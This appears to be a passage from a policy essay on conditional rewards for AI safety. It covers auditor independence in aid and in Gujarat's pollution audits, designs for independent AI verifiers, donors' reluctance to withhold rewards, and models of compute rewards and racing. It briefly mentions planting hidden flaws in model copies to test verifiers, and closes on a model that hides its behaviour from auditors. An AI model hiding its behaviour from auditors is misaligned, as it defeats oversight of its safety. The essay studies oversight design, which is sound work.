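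Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues (2025), in *Counter-verification in performance-based financing*, analysed the reports of the firm's 14 missions between September 2020 and December 2023. The programme's rules tolerate a gap of 10% between the first check and the second. The average gap ranged from 6.1% for assessments of the three agencies to 22.5% for the number of services at referral hospitals. Service counts were within the tolerance on only one mission for the hospitals and four for the primary clinics, and neither clearly improved. The gaps in the clinics' quality scores grew from the ninth mission onwards.

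The firm could not do some re-checks because nobody had done the first check. This happened eight times at the community level and five times for the agencies, and the firm did not explain why in its reports. On six missions, the firm also could not check invoices, for reasons such as the agencies entering data late or the web portal being under maintenance.

A gap between the two checks does not show which was wrong. Kiendrébéogo and colleagues mainly blame services that did not meet the programme's definitions and poor records. Staff kept some paper files on the floor or in corridors. The missions began in 2020 but covered work from as far back as 2016, so some papers may have gone missing after an honest first check. Other signs were more suspicious, such as invoices filled in with different inks. Many faults persisted from one mission to the next because few people acted on the recommendations.

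Six of the study's nine authors had carried out, commissioned or funded the re-checks. Two outside researchers did the analysis, but they relied on the firm's own reports. The study calls counter-verification critical and says it deters manipulation, but doesn't compare the programme with one that lacked it. It concedes that the savings from preventing false claims were probably small and may not justify the cost. This concession is more convincing because several authors had an interest in saying the opposite.

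### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

The strongest test of auditor independence comes from environmental regulation, not aid. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure the plant's pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report.

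*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the pollution audits were unreliable. The average fee was about $480 (at 50 rupees to the dollar), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. An auditor who took every measurement would have lost money, so some auditors probably invented readings.

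The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They chose about half the plants at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor it had to accept, and paid the auditors a flat $900 per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

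Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks put 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without being so low that they looked odd.

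Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed the plant complied. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of the auditors' dust readings were still in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also make the estimate larger. Capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

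This is better evidence than the study in Côte d'Ivoire because the researchers assigned plants at random, had a separate measurement of the truth, and tracked the effects through to pollution itself. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came at least largely from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The experiment cannot show which incentive mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor may still invent readings. If plants can choose their auditors, lenient auditors still win business, even with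 back-checks. This argument is plausible, and it implies that a government that copied only the cheapest part should not expect an 80% improvement.

The new system also did nothing about plants that avoided audits altogether. Around 30% in each group submitted no report in a typical year. Conditional release would deal with this more easily, since a developer that refused an audit would get no reward.

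### Who audits AI companies now

Under the White House accord, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to assess whether each company's internal controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and the White House announced no way to enforce the accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

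This resembles Gujarat's old system and is in some ways weaker, because Gujarat's plants at least had to send every audit to a regulator that could close them. The accord's auditors could also face the same pressure to lower their fees. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor at A-LIGN calls for rules for auditors, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. A-LIGN could profit from such rules, but the fees in Gujarat suggest the worry is justified.

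A government institute doesn't need developers' fees, but it depends on politicians. The US testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government fired the centre's director within days of the appointment, and the next director resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform.

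CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money. Both could happen. The administration wants American companies to lead in AI, so, like an aid donor with a budget to spend, it has a reason to welcome good results.

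Outsiders also struggle to judge official tests if they cannot see the standards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not making its rules for frontier AI public.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR have a different weakness, which is that they need companies to cooperate. METR relies mainly on donations, so it doesn't need to sell a favourable verdict, and it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's risk reports. But it can examine only what companies agree to show it, and some give it free use of their models. A company that disliked its findings could decline to take part next time, and the most secretive companies may never invite it in.

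A law can force companies to give verifiers access, so the independent verification organisations in the MONITOR Act could have more power than METR or the accord's auditors, neither of which can compel it. But the government had also certified all the auditors in Gujarat. If developers could choose any licensed verifier and pay it directly, they could still look for a lenient one.

| Verifier | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who decides what to publish? |
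|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the accord | The company | The company | The company | The company, unless their contract says otherwise |
| CAISSI | The government | Taxpayers | The company, voluntarily | The government |
| METR | METR and the company, by agreement | Mainly donors, with free model use from companies | The company, voluntarily | METR, within limits agreed with the company |
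| Licensed private verifier | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | The company, under legal duty | Depends on the law |

### Secrets and security

Outside auditors can do at least some of the work of examining AI models if the companies help, as METR has shown with four leading companies. The work is hard, though, and one objection to outside auditors is that AI is too complicated for them. Duball reports that after the accord was signed, President Trump told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

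Companies have a stronger case when they worry about security. An auditor with wide access could leak a training method to a competitor, and a spy who broke into the auditor's computers might gain access to the model. Auditors can reduce this risk by working at the company's offices, on its machines, without taking copies away. The company can then check their notes for secrets before they leave. But it might also remove criticism, so the two sides need to agree in advance on a list of what it may remove. A regulator should be able to see the original notes.

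Randomly assigning auditors makes the problem worse, because an auditor who moves between companies eventually learns all of their secrets. Banning auditors from working for any developer for a year or two after an audit would help, though it would put some experts off auditing.

Publishing a full report could help criminals get round a model's safeguards. The auditor can withhold the details of a fault until the company has fixed it, while still publishing the verdict, the tests behind it and a list of what the company refused to show. Without that list, readers could mistake a narrow audit for a thorough one.

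### A design for AI verifiers

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a regulator, not the developer, should choose and pay the verifier. The regulator could keep a list of qualified verifiers, pick one at random for each audit, and pay a fixed fee from a fund to which all developers contribute. The fee would have to cover the full cost of the work. If one verifier in five is lenient, a developer that can choose will pick a lenient one every time, but random assignment would reduce the chance of getting one to 20%.

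Assigning verifiers by lottery works less well if only two or three organisations are qualified, compared with the 34 to 42 audit firms in Gujarat. Each AI verifier would know that it would soon be assigned to the same company again. Its staff might also hope for jobs there, at salaries that audit fees could not match. The regulator would need to qualify more verifiers before it could rely on the lottery.

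The stakes are also much higher for AI. In Gujarat, the best auditors earned $350 more per audit than the worst, and the plants were small or medium-sized businesses. In the earlier licensing example, a release was worth $2 billion to the developer, so a modest bonus for accuracy would not outweigh what the developer could offer an auditor. The threat of losing all future audit work would be a stronger incentive, but only if the regulator was likely to notice a bad audit.

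Back-checks make that more likely, but the regulator would need to back-check a larger share of audits than in Gujarat. If each audit has a 20% chance of a back-check, a team that audits 15 plants a year, the most Gujarat allowed, has a 96% chance of at least one. A team that audits two AI models a year has only a 36% chance. A second team should therefore repeat part of every audit that could lead to a large reward.

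Repeating a test is easier with AI than with chimney dust in one respect, because the dust changes from day to day, while a company can save an exact copy of a model for the second team to test. It must also save the surrounding software and the records of the first tests, since missing records can hamper a second check, as they did in Côte d'Ivoire.

Paying for accuracy is harder, because there may be no right answer to compare with. A safety case can't be measured the way dust can, so two competent reviewers may disagree about it. Duflo and colleagues mention theoretical work by Rahman on a contract in which the payer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly arrange for a few people at a company to hide a flaw in a test copy of a model, and pay the verifier more for finding it. This would test how well the verifier finds the kinds of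 flaw that someone thought to plant, but it would be weaker evidence of how well the verifier finds unfamiliar dangers.

Someone also has to watch the regulator. CAISSI's recent history suggests that the regulator should have a secure budget, a director politicians cannot easily dismiss, and a legal duty to publish. American financial auditing offers a partial model. Since 2002 a non-profit body has decided who may audit public companies, investigated the auditors and fined them. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

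| Part of the design | Best evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by lot | Part of the Gujarat package | Its effect alone, and with very few verifiers |
| Fixed fee from a shared fund | Part of the Gujarat package | Its effect alone, and where a verdict is worth billions |
| Unannounced back-checks | Part of the Gujarat package, with tentative signs of a separate effect | Whether a second AI team would catch the first team's mistakes |
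| Pay for accuracy | Reports changed when it began in Gujarat | Planted flaws as a measure of accuracy |
| Access required by law | Reasoning only: without it, companies can refuse | Whether auditors could see enough without leaks |
| Published verdicts and limits | Reasoning only | Whether publication would make verifiers more careful or more timid |
| Secure budget and leadership for the regulator | Reasoning from CAISSI's problems | Whether it would protect the regulator from political pressure |

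The six companies could test part of this without waiting for Congress. They could pay their audit fees into a common fund and have an outside body assign auditors at random, with a second auditor repeating some of the tests. Six companies are too few for an experiment like Gujarat's, but the repeated tests would at least show how often two auditors of the same model agree.

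## Would the payer withhold the reward?

A condition works only if the recipient expects to lose the reward by failing. The $3 million repair campaign in the pump example was worth $4.8 million to the ministry, because it raised the chance of earning $12 million by 40 percentage points. That figure assumes the donor never pays after a failure. If the ministry thinks the donor would still pay after half of failures, the campaign adds only $2.4 million and is no longer worth doing for the money.

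The recipient must also expect to be paid after a success. If *s* is the chance of payment after a success and *f* is the chance after a failure, the campaign is worth (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (*s* − *f*) × *B* to the recipient. A payer who is likely to withhold payment after a success therefore weakens the incentive, just as one who is likely to pay after a failure does.

| Chance of payment after success | Chance of payment after failure | Value of the $3 million campaign to the ministry |
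|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $4.8 million |
| 100% | 50% | $2.4 million |
| 50% | 0% | $2.4 million |
| 50% | 50% | $0 |

Doubts about payment may have weakened a scheme run by the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that offers large grants to countries that score well on indicators such as control of corruption. Öhler and colleagues, whose study Dijkstra discusses, found that countries with a real chance of qualifying improved their corruption scores between the scheme's announcement in 2002 and 2006, but not afterwards. The researchers suggest that governments had become unsure whether the aid would come.

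### Why donors pay after a failure

Before the deadline, a donor can threaten to withhold the reward without giving anything up. Once the ministry has failed, withholding can't improve that year's result, and the donor has several reasons to pay. The governments that miss their targets are usually among the poorest, so a cut hurts the people the donor wanted to help, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. The donor is also under pressure to spend its budget, and that pressure had already weakened the reform loans of the 1980s. And a donor government may need the same ministers' help with trade or security.

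Lee and Medina (2019), cited by Dijkstra, surveyed 46 people who worked on education at five aid agencies. Sixty per cent said they tended to change an indicator when the recipient missed it, because refusing to pay was politically difficult. Fifty-four per cent had experience of reducing or ending funding, but the agency often moved the money to a part of the same project that did not depend on results. The survey is small and its percentages are of respondents, so the share of money that donors pay despite missed targets could be higher or lower.

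Redirecting forfeited money can even reward failure. The European Union pays part of its budget support in variable tranches, instalments that depend on how many targets a government meets. In Rwanda, the EU sometimes spent money the government had forfeited on projects in the same sector. The ministry responsible for the targets could then gain projects by missing them, while the payment for meeting them went to the finance ministry.

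Donors can also pay late. When governments missed targets in the World Bank's education operations in Tanzania, Nepal and Mozambique, donors often carried the money over, redesigned the programme or interpreted the targets more loosely. Delay is a weak penalty. If the ministry in the pump example can borrow at 10% a year, receiving $12 million one year late costs it about $1.1 million. The repair campaign raises the ministry's chance of success by 40 percentage points, so the campaign is then worth only about $440,000 to it.

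Some of this leniency was reasonable. During the programme, Nepal replaced 75 districts with 753 local governments, which then had to run the schools. Tanzania abolished school fees in 2015, and enrolment grew so much that some targets became hard to reach. A donor that insisted on those targets would have punished the government for letting more children into school.

Donors do withhold some money. Variable tranches, the part of the aid tied to targets, usually make up no more than 20% of budget support, so a government that misses a quarter of its targets might lose 5% of the total. Dijkstra reports that the resulting delays and uncertainty led several governments to borrow more at home. Yet there seems to be no evidence that governments meet these targets more reliably than they meet the conditions for the fixed part.

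Dijkstra concludes that withholding the reward is hardest when the recipient is a government and the payer is a single donor country or the EU. Withholding seems to have been less of a problem for Gavi and for the Girls' Education Challenge, which paid charities, though Dijkstra warns that there is little information on this. The World Bank belongs to many countries and still let payments roll over, so shared ownership alone does not make a payer strict.

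### What withholding would cost an AI payer

A government that blocks a model may lose tax revenue, a product its agencies want, and some of its lead over a foreign rival. If only one developer fails the safety standard, the government's agencies can still buy from the others. The standard would be much harder to enforce if every frontier developer failed it, especially if a Chinese company were about to release a similar model.

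A large reward can make up for some leniency. In the earlier licensing example, $100 million of safety work raised the chance of approval from 60% to 90% for a release worth $2 billion. The developer would break even if the regulator refused only one in six of the models that fell short. But the other five would still go on sale, so a regulator that cares about the models themselves needs to be stricter.

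An investor that withholds money from a developer can reduce the value of its own stake. Suppose it has a $20 billion stake and has promised another $10 billion if the developer passes a safety audit. If the developer fails and withholding the money lowers the value of the stake by 15%, the investor loses $3 billion. It might prefer to accept a new audit date rather than take that loss.

A cloud company that withholds compute loses rent and saves little, because it has already paid for the chips and the building. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an analyst who estimated that SpaceX would earn $3 billion to $4 billion a year from its first lease to Anthropic, of which more than $2.5 billion would be cash profit. The analyst did not expect Musk to leave such expensive chips idle.

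### SpaceX's claim on Anthropic's compute

That lease is the most prominent public case of a supplier attaching a safety condition to compute. In May 2026 Anthropic announced it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then wrote on X that the company reserved the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

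Roytburg reports that the press release did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Musk did not say how anyone would measure harm or who would judge it. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. A recipient can't work towards a condition like this because it doesn't know what would count as failing.

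Accounts of the lease's length also conflicted. SpaceX's stock market filing, which Willison quotes, said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its headline figure on those terms. A week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the compute back if supplies became "super tight".

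These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a contract that runs to 2029 guarantees only a few months if either side can leave on 90 days' notice. But SpaceX could give notice for any reason, so it did not need a safety condition to get its chips back, and the reason Musk gave was commercial.

Since then the companies have made the deal bigger and harder to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their filings. In October Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give the required 90 days' notice to cancel before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If SpaceX discovered serious harm in December 2026, it could not take back any compute under these terms until about April 2027, unless the contracts contain a separate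 safety clause.

SpaceX told the US financial regulator in June that it could easily find other customers for the compute it rents out, because frontier compute was scarce. If so, withholding compute would cost it little. But one customer, which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money from renting compute to those two companies. At the full rate, SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion for each month that Anthropic's share of the chips went unused.

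SpaceX's threat to reclaim Colossus 1 over safety is more credible when chips are scarce. When the deal began, SpaceX had chips to spare. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cites a report that the company was using only 11% of their potential. Reclaiming Colossus 1 then would probably have left much of it idle. In a shortage, SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models, which compete with Anthropic's. But Anthropic would also have more reason to suspect that a complaint about safety was an excuse.

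### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Less than a year later, Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never kept this promise, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, after both of the team's leaders resigned. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

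In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI instead described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety work across the company, not to one team. Under that interpretation, the chips that other safety researchers used would also count, and the Superalignment team's share alone would not show whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

The pledge was too vague for outsiders to settle the matter. ConductAtlas notes that it did not define how to measure compute or provide for anyone to verify it. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and used 300 units the following year. At 5% of the original 100, it would owe safety research five units that year, less than 2% of what it used. The New Yorker's figure might then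 be close to the minimum the pledge required, although Fortune's sources said OpenAI fell well short.

A verifier could have resolved some of this, but OpenAI would still have faced no penalty, because it was both payer and recipient and nobody outside the company controlled a reward that depended on the 20%.

### Withholding for the wrong reasons

The US government has been willing to withhold market access from a leading developer. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said that complying would require disabling the models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller,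 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

So a government may act even when it fears losing a product or falling behind China. But the ban lasted only 18 days, and the government imposed it suddenly rather than as the agreed consequence of a failed test. A developer can't learn from such a ban which safety work would keep its next model on the market.

A second dispute is more worrying. In February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal court largely sided with the company in August,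 ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech.

In September an appeals panel voted 2–1 to uphold the label, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found ample support for the department's view that relying on Claude was a security risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since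 2018.

Whoever wins, Anthropic lost government business after refusing to drop limits it considered important for safety. Developers who expect an agency to use its power over market access this way have a reason to please the officials in charge, which may do little to make models safer. In the formula, *s* falls because a safe company can still lose the reward, and *f* rises because an unsafe company with friends in government may keep it.

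### Rules, judges, smaller penalties and appeals

A payer can bind itself by publishing the rules before the recipient starts work. The rules should state, for each possible result, what the recipient gets, which excuses count and where any forfeited money goes. An aid agency that must spend its budget could give forfeited money to another country, so that it neither loses the money nor rewards the failure. Similarly, a foundation could pass forfeited compute to another research group, and a cloud company could keep a waiting list of customers to take it. A regulator that refuses a licence has nothing to pass on, so reallocation does not reduce its losses.

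Fixed rules can't cover every surprise, such as Tanzania's abolition of school fees. Like all-or-nothing payment, they also put more pressure on the verifier.

A separate body could judge the excuses and decide on payment. Its members should not have a budget to spend, a product to sell or a share in the developer. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic could have named an outside panel and defined harm, for example as a model causing deaths or helping to build a biological weapon. Anthropic would then have known what to avoid, and SpaceX could not have used the condition as a pretext to take back chips it wanted for itself. In a government scheme, this body would need the same protection from politicians as the regulator, though a future government could still replace its members or change the law.

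Smaller penalties are easier to impose. Suppose a regulator would ban a failing model only 10% of the time, because a ban costs the developer $2 billion and angers its customers. The expected penalty is $200 million. If the regulator could instead limit the model to approved customers, costing the developer $1 billion, it might do so 60% of the time, for an expected penalty of $600 million. But a penalty can also be too small, as the EU's variable tranches show. Partial release is also unsuitable for some dangers, since a single approved customer could leak a model that helps people make weapons.

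A developer should be able to appeal, but the appeal has to be quick. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still in the courts nine months after the president's order. For a release that earns $2 billion over a year, a nine-month delay costs the developer about $1.5 billion even if it wins the appeal. A regulator could give the developer written reasons and a chance to respond before acting, and a specialist panel could decide appeals within 30 days. The restriction should normally stay in force during the appeal, or a developer could put a dangerous model on sale just by objecting.

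Appeals mainly correct decisions that are too strict, because a developer that wrongly keeps its licence won't complain and the people at risk may never hear about the decision. A regulator should therefore have to publish every waiver, postponed deadline and changed target, with its reasons, and let outsiders challenge these decisions before the same appeals panel.

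## Should the reward be compute, money or market access?

Compute given as a reward for safety could help a developer build a more dangerous model. An aid donor that pays for false results, such as vaccinations that never happened, has usually just wasted its money, but releasing compute for false safety results may leave the world in more danger than offering no reward at all.

Suppose a developer's total risk is its compute multiplied by the risk per unit of compute. The developer reaches a milestone that shows it has cut the risk per unit by 20%. If the payer then releases 25% more compute, total risk returns to its original level, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. In general, an increase in compute of *r*/(1 − *r*) cancels out a cut of *r* in the risk per unit.

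Now suppose only 53% of the measured gain is real, as surveys suggested for the additional vaccinations Gavi paid for. The true cut is then 10.6%, and the payer can release only about 12% more compute without raising total risk.

| Share of the measured gain that is real | True cut in risk per unit | Largest release that leaves total risk no higher | Total risk after a 20% release |
|---|---|---|---|
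| 100% | 20% | 25% | 4% lower |
| 53% | 10.6% | 12% | 7% higher |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% higher |

Releasing 25% more compute cancels the improvement even if the whole gain is real. Releasing 12% more would leave total risk about 10% lower if the whole gain is real, and roughly unchanged if only 53% of it is.

Nobody knows whether risk rises in proportion to compute. If it rose with the square of compute, the limit would be 12%, even if the safety gain were entirely genuine, compared with 56% if it rose with the square root. A careful payer would have to start near 12%.

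### Reserving the compute

The payer could release compute only for safety research. According to the AI Futures Project, some of this research needs a lot of compute, such as work to improve the monitoring of deployed models. Chips used this way should add little risk, and the findings may lower the risk from all other chips.

A developer that receives compute for safety research can move the chips it already used for safety to other work. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a stock market filing quoted by Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Suppose a company has 100 chips, uses five of them for safety and receives 20 more for safety research. It could put the 20 new chips on safety and move the original five to building stronger models. The reward would then add only 15 chips to safety research and five to capabilities. To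 prevent this, the contract has to require 25 chips for safety, as a compute floor would, and someone has to check that the work on them is safety research.

Compute reserved for customers is easier to check. A chip serving customers is not training the next model. If it adds a quarter as much risk as the developer's average chip, the limit in the example rises from 25% to 100%. But more use means more chances for misuse, and the extra sales help pay for more research chips next year.

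Giving the compute to outside researchers avoids some of these problems. A university group that wins 1,000 chips for a year is unlikely to train a frontier model with them, and it has no existing fleet of chips to switch to capability research. Its discoveries might still make other people's models more capable.

Money and market access can also add risk, though less directly. A developer can spend a cash prize on chips. Permission to sell a model exposes the public to that model and brings in revenue that can fund the next one.

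### Gan's calculations

Economic models can show how a developer might respond to a reward or a rule, but the results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. Three papers by the economist Li Gan, all from November 2026, build on the AI Futures Project's scenario of 18 months of full-speed development with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also repeats the calculations with a 25% chance. The papers assume that companies use 50% of their compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and that safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. All the risk figures below are calculated from these assumptions, because nobody has measured such risks.

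In the paper on allocating compute, Gan considers a single company that follows a regulator's instructions. If the company takes compute from customers to raise the safety share from 5% to about 15% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if customers give up the same amount but the company does more of the safety work early, starting with more than a third of its compute on safety and returning to 5% by the time capability has risen halfway, about 15 months in. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% to begin with, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

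Early safety work helps more in this model because its results protect everything the company builds later. Customers also lose less early on, because AI models are weaker and compute is scarcer. But conditional release provides safety compute only after a company has passed a milestone, which may be after the most useful months have gone. A funder could lend some of the compute at the start and end the loan if the company missed the milestone.

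The paper also compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but delays better models for customers. If the chips used for capability research can serve customers as soon as that research ends, the delay does more harm, and it is better to take the compute from customers. Research becomes the better source when a company already devotes more than 64% of its compute to it, because a small cut in such a large share causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from research. But that figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share spent on capability research could be below 64%.

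A regulator might also want to promise limits on both monthly risk and delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that it can meet both limits only if safety research is productive enough. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety knowledge, so the danger must be halved 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes almost three months even with all compute on safety, or about 17 months in total. The regulator allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months is too short and no rule can meet both limits.

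Gan finds a rule that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends a year only on safety, then develops its models at the original pace while still putting all spare compute into safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' services. A company would need a very large reward or a legal requirement to follow this rule.

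Paying for inputs, such as the share of compute given to safety, could reward a company for increasing the danger. Gan tests compute floors that give 25% of compute to safety and about 8% to capability research. If the safety research achieves nothing, these floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower progress means more months spent running dangerous models. A company that met the floors could still earn its reward.

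### When companies race

Neither of those papers includes competitors, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does. In that paper, the prize is commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it gets there early. Each of three companies gains the full benefit of its own speed but takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

A safety requirement then achieves less than a regulator might expect. If all three companies must use 25% of their compute for safety, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% and leave no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint value, would reduce that chance to about 4%.

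Better safety research has a similar drawback. If it became 25% more productive and no company sped up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies race faster when the danger is lower, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

The model probably exaggerates this response. Its companies earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose no revenue by abandoning them, whereas any real company would. Gan also sets the strength of the competition so that the companies choose to spend 50% on capability research, instead of estimating that strength from evidence. The gap between racing and a common limit also depends on the starting risk, shrinking from 69 percentage points to 21 when that risk is 25%.

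Still, the basic mechanism is plausible. Rewarding safety with money or compute does not remove the incentive to be first, and the extra compute could help a company get there sooner. Conditional market access does better because a company can't sell an unsafe model even if it finishes first. But a company that was confident of passing would still have a reason to race, and a company could use an unsafe model internally unless the condition covered that too.

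Cheap compute can be harmful even if developers can freely spend it on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) analyzes a model in which developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. If both rise with the square root of the compute spent on them, and each 1% gain in performance makes the system 1.5% less safe, a developer that doubles its compute on both lowers its odds of avoiding disaster by 16%. If each 1% gain in performance instead makes the system 0.5% less safe, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%. Whether a compute reward helps therefore depends on how much harder it gets to make an AI system safe as its performance improves, which nobody knows.

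### Ordinary harms and public warnings

A payer might want to prevent everyday failures as well as catastrophes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. Tsoy considers an AI company that supplies a model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of such failures. The businesses will pay more for a safer model, but the supplier receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them, so it may do too little.

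In this model, subsidies raise both safety and profits, but the government has to pay for them. Audits against a minimum standard, or fines for accidents, also raise safety and need little public money, but they reduce profits. A very strict standard could drive the supplier out of the market, while a standard the businesses already exceed has no effect.

A subsidy can also go to the wrong recipient. In the model, if the businesses already do some safety training, subsidising the supplier leaves total safety unchanged, because the businesses cut their own training by exactly as much as the supplier's extra work helps them. To raise total safety, the government has to subsidise the businesses instead, or pay the supplier so much that the businesses stop doing safety training altogether. Similarly, a foundation may pay for research that a company would have funded itself.

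Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. The second assumption is hard to accept given the record of auditors in Gujarat and of donors that pay after failures. The comparison between subsidies and fines is probably sound for ordinary faults that a company can reduce with more training data, but it offers little guidance on a model that hides its behaviour from auditors.

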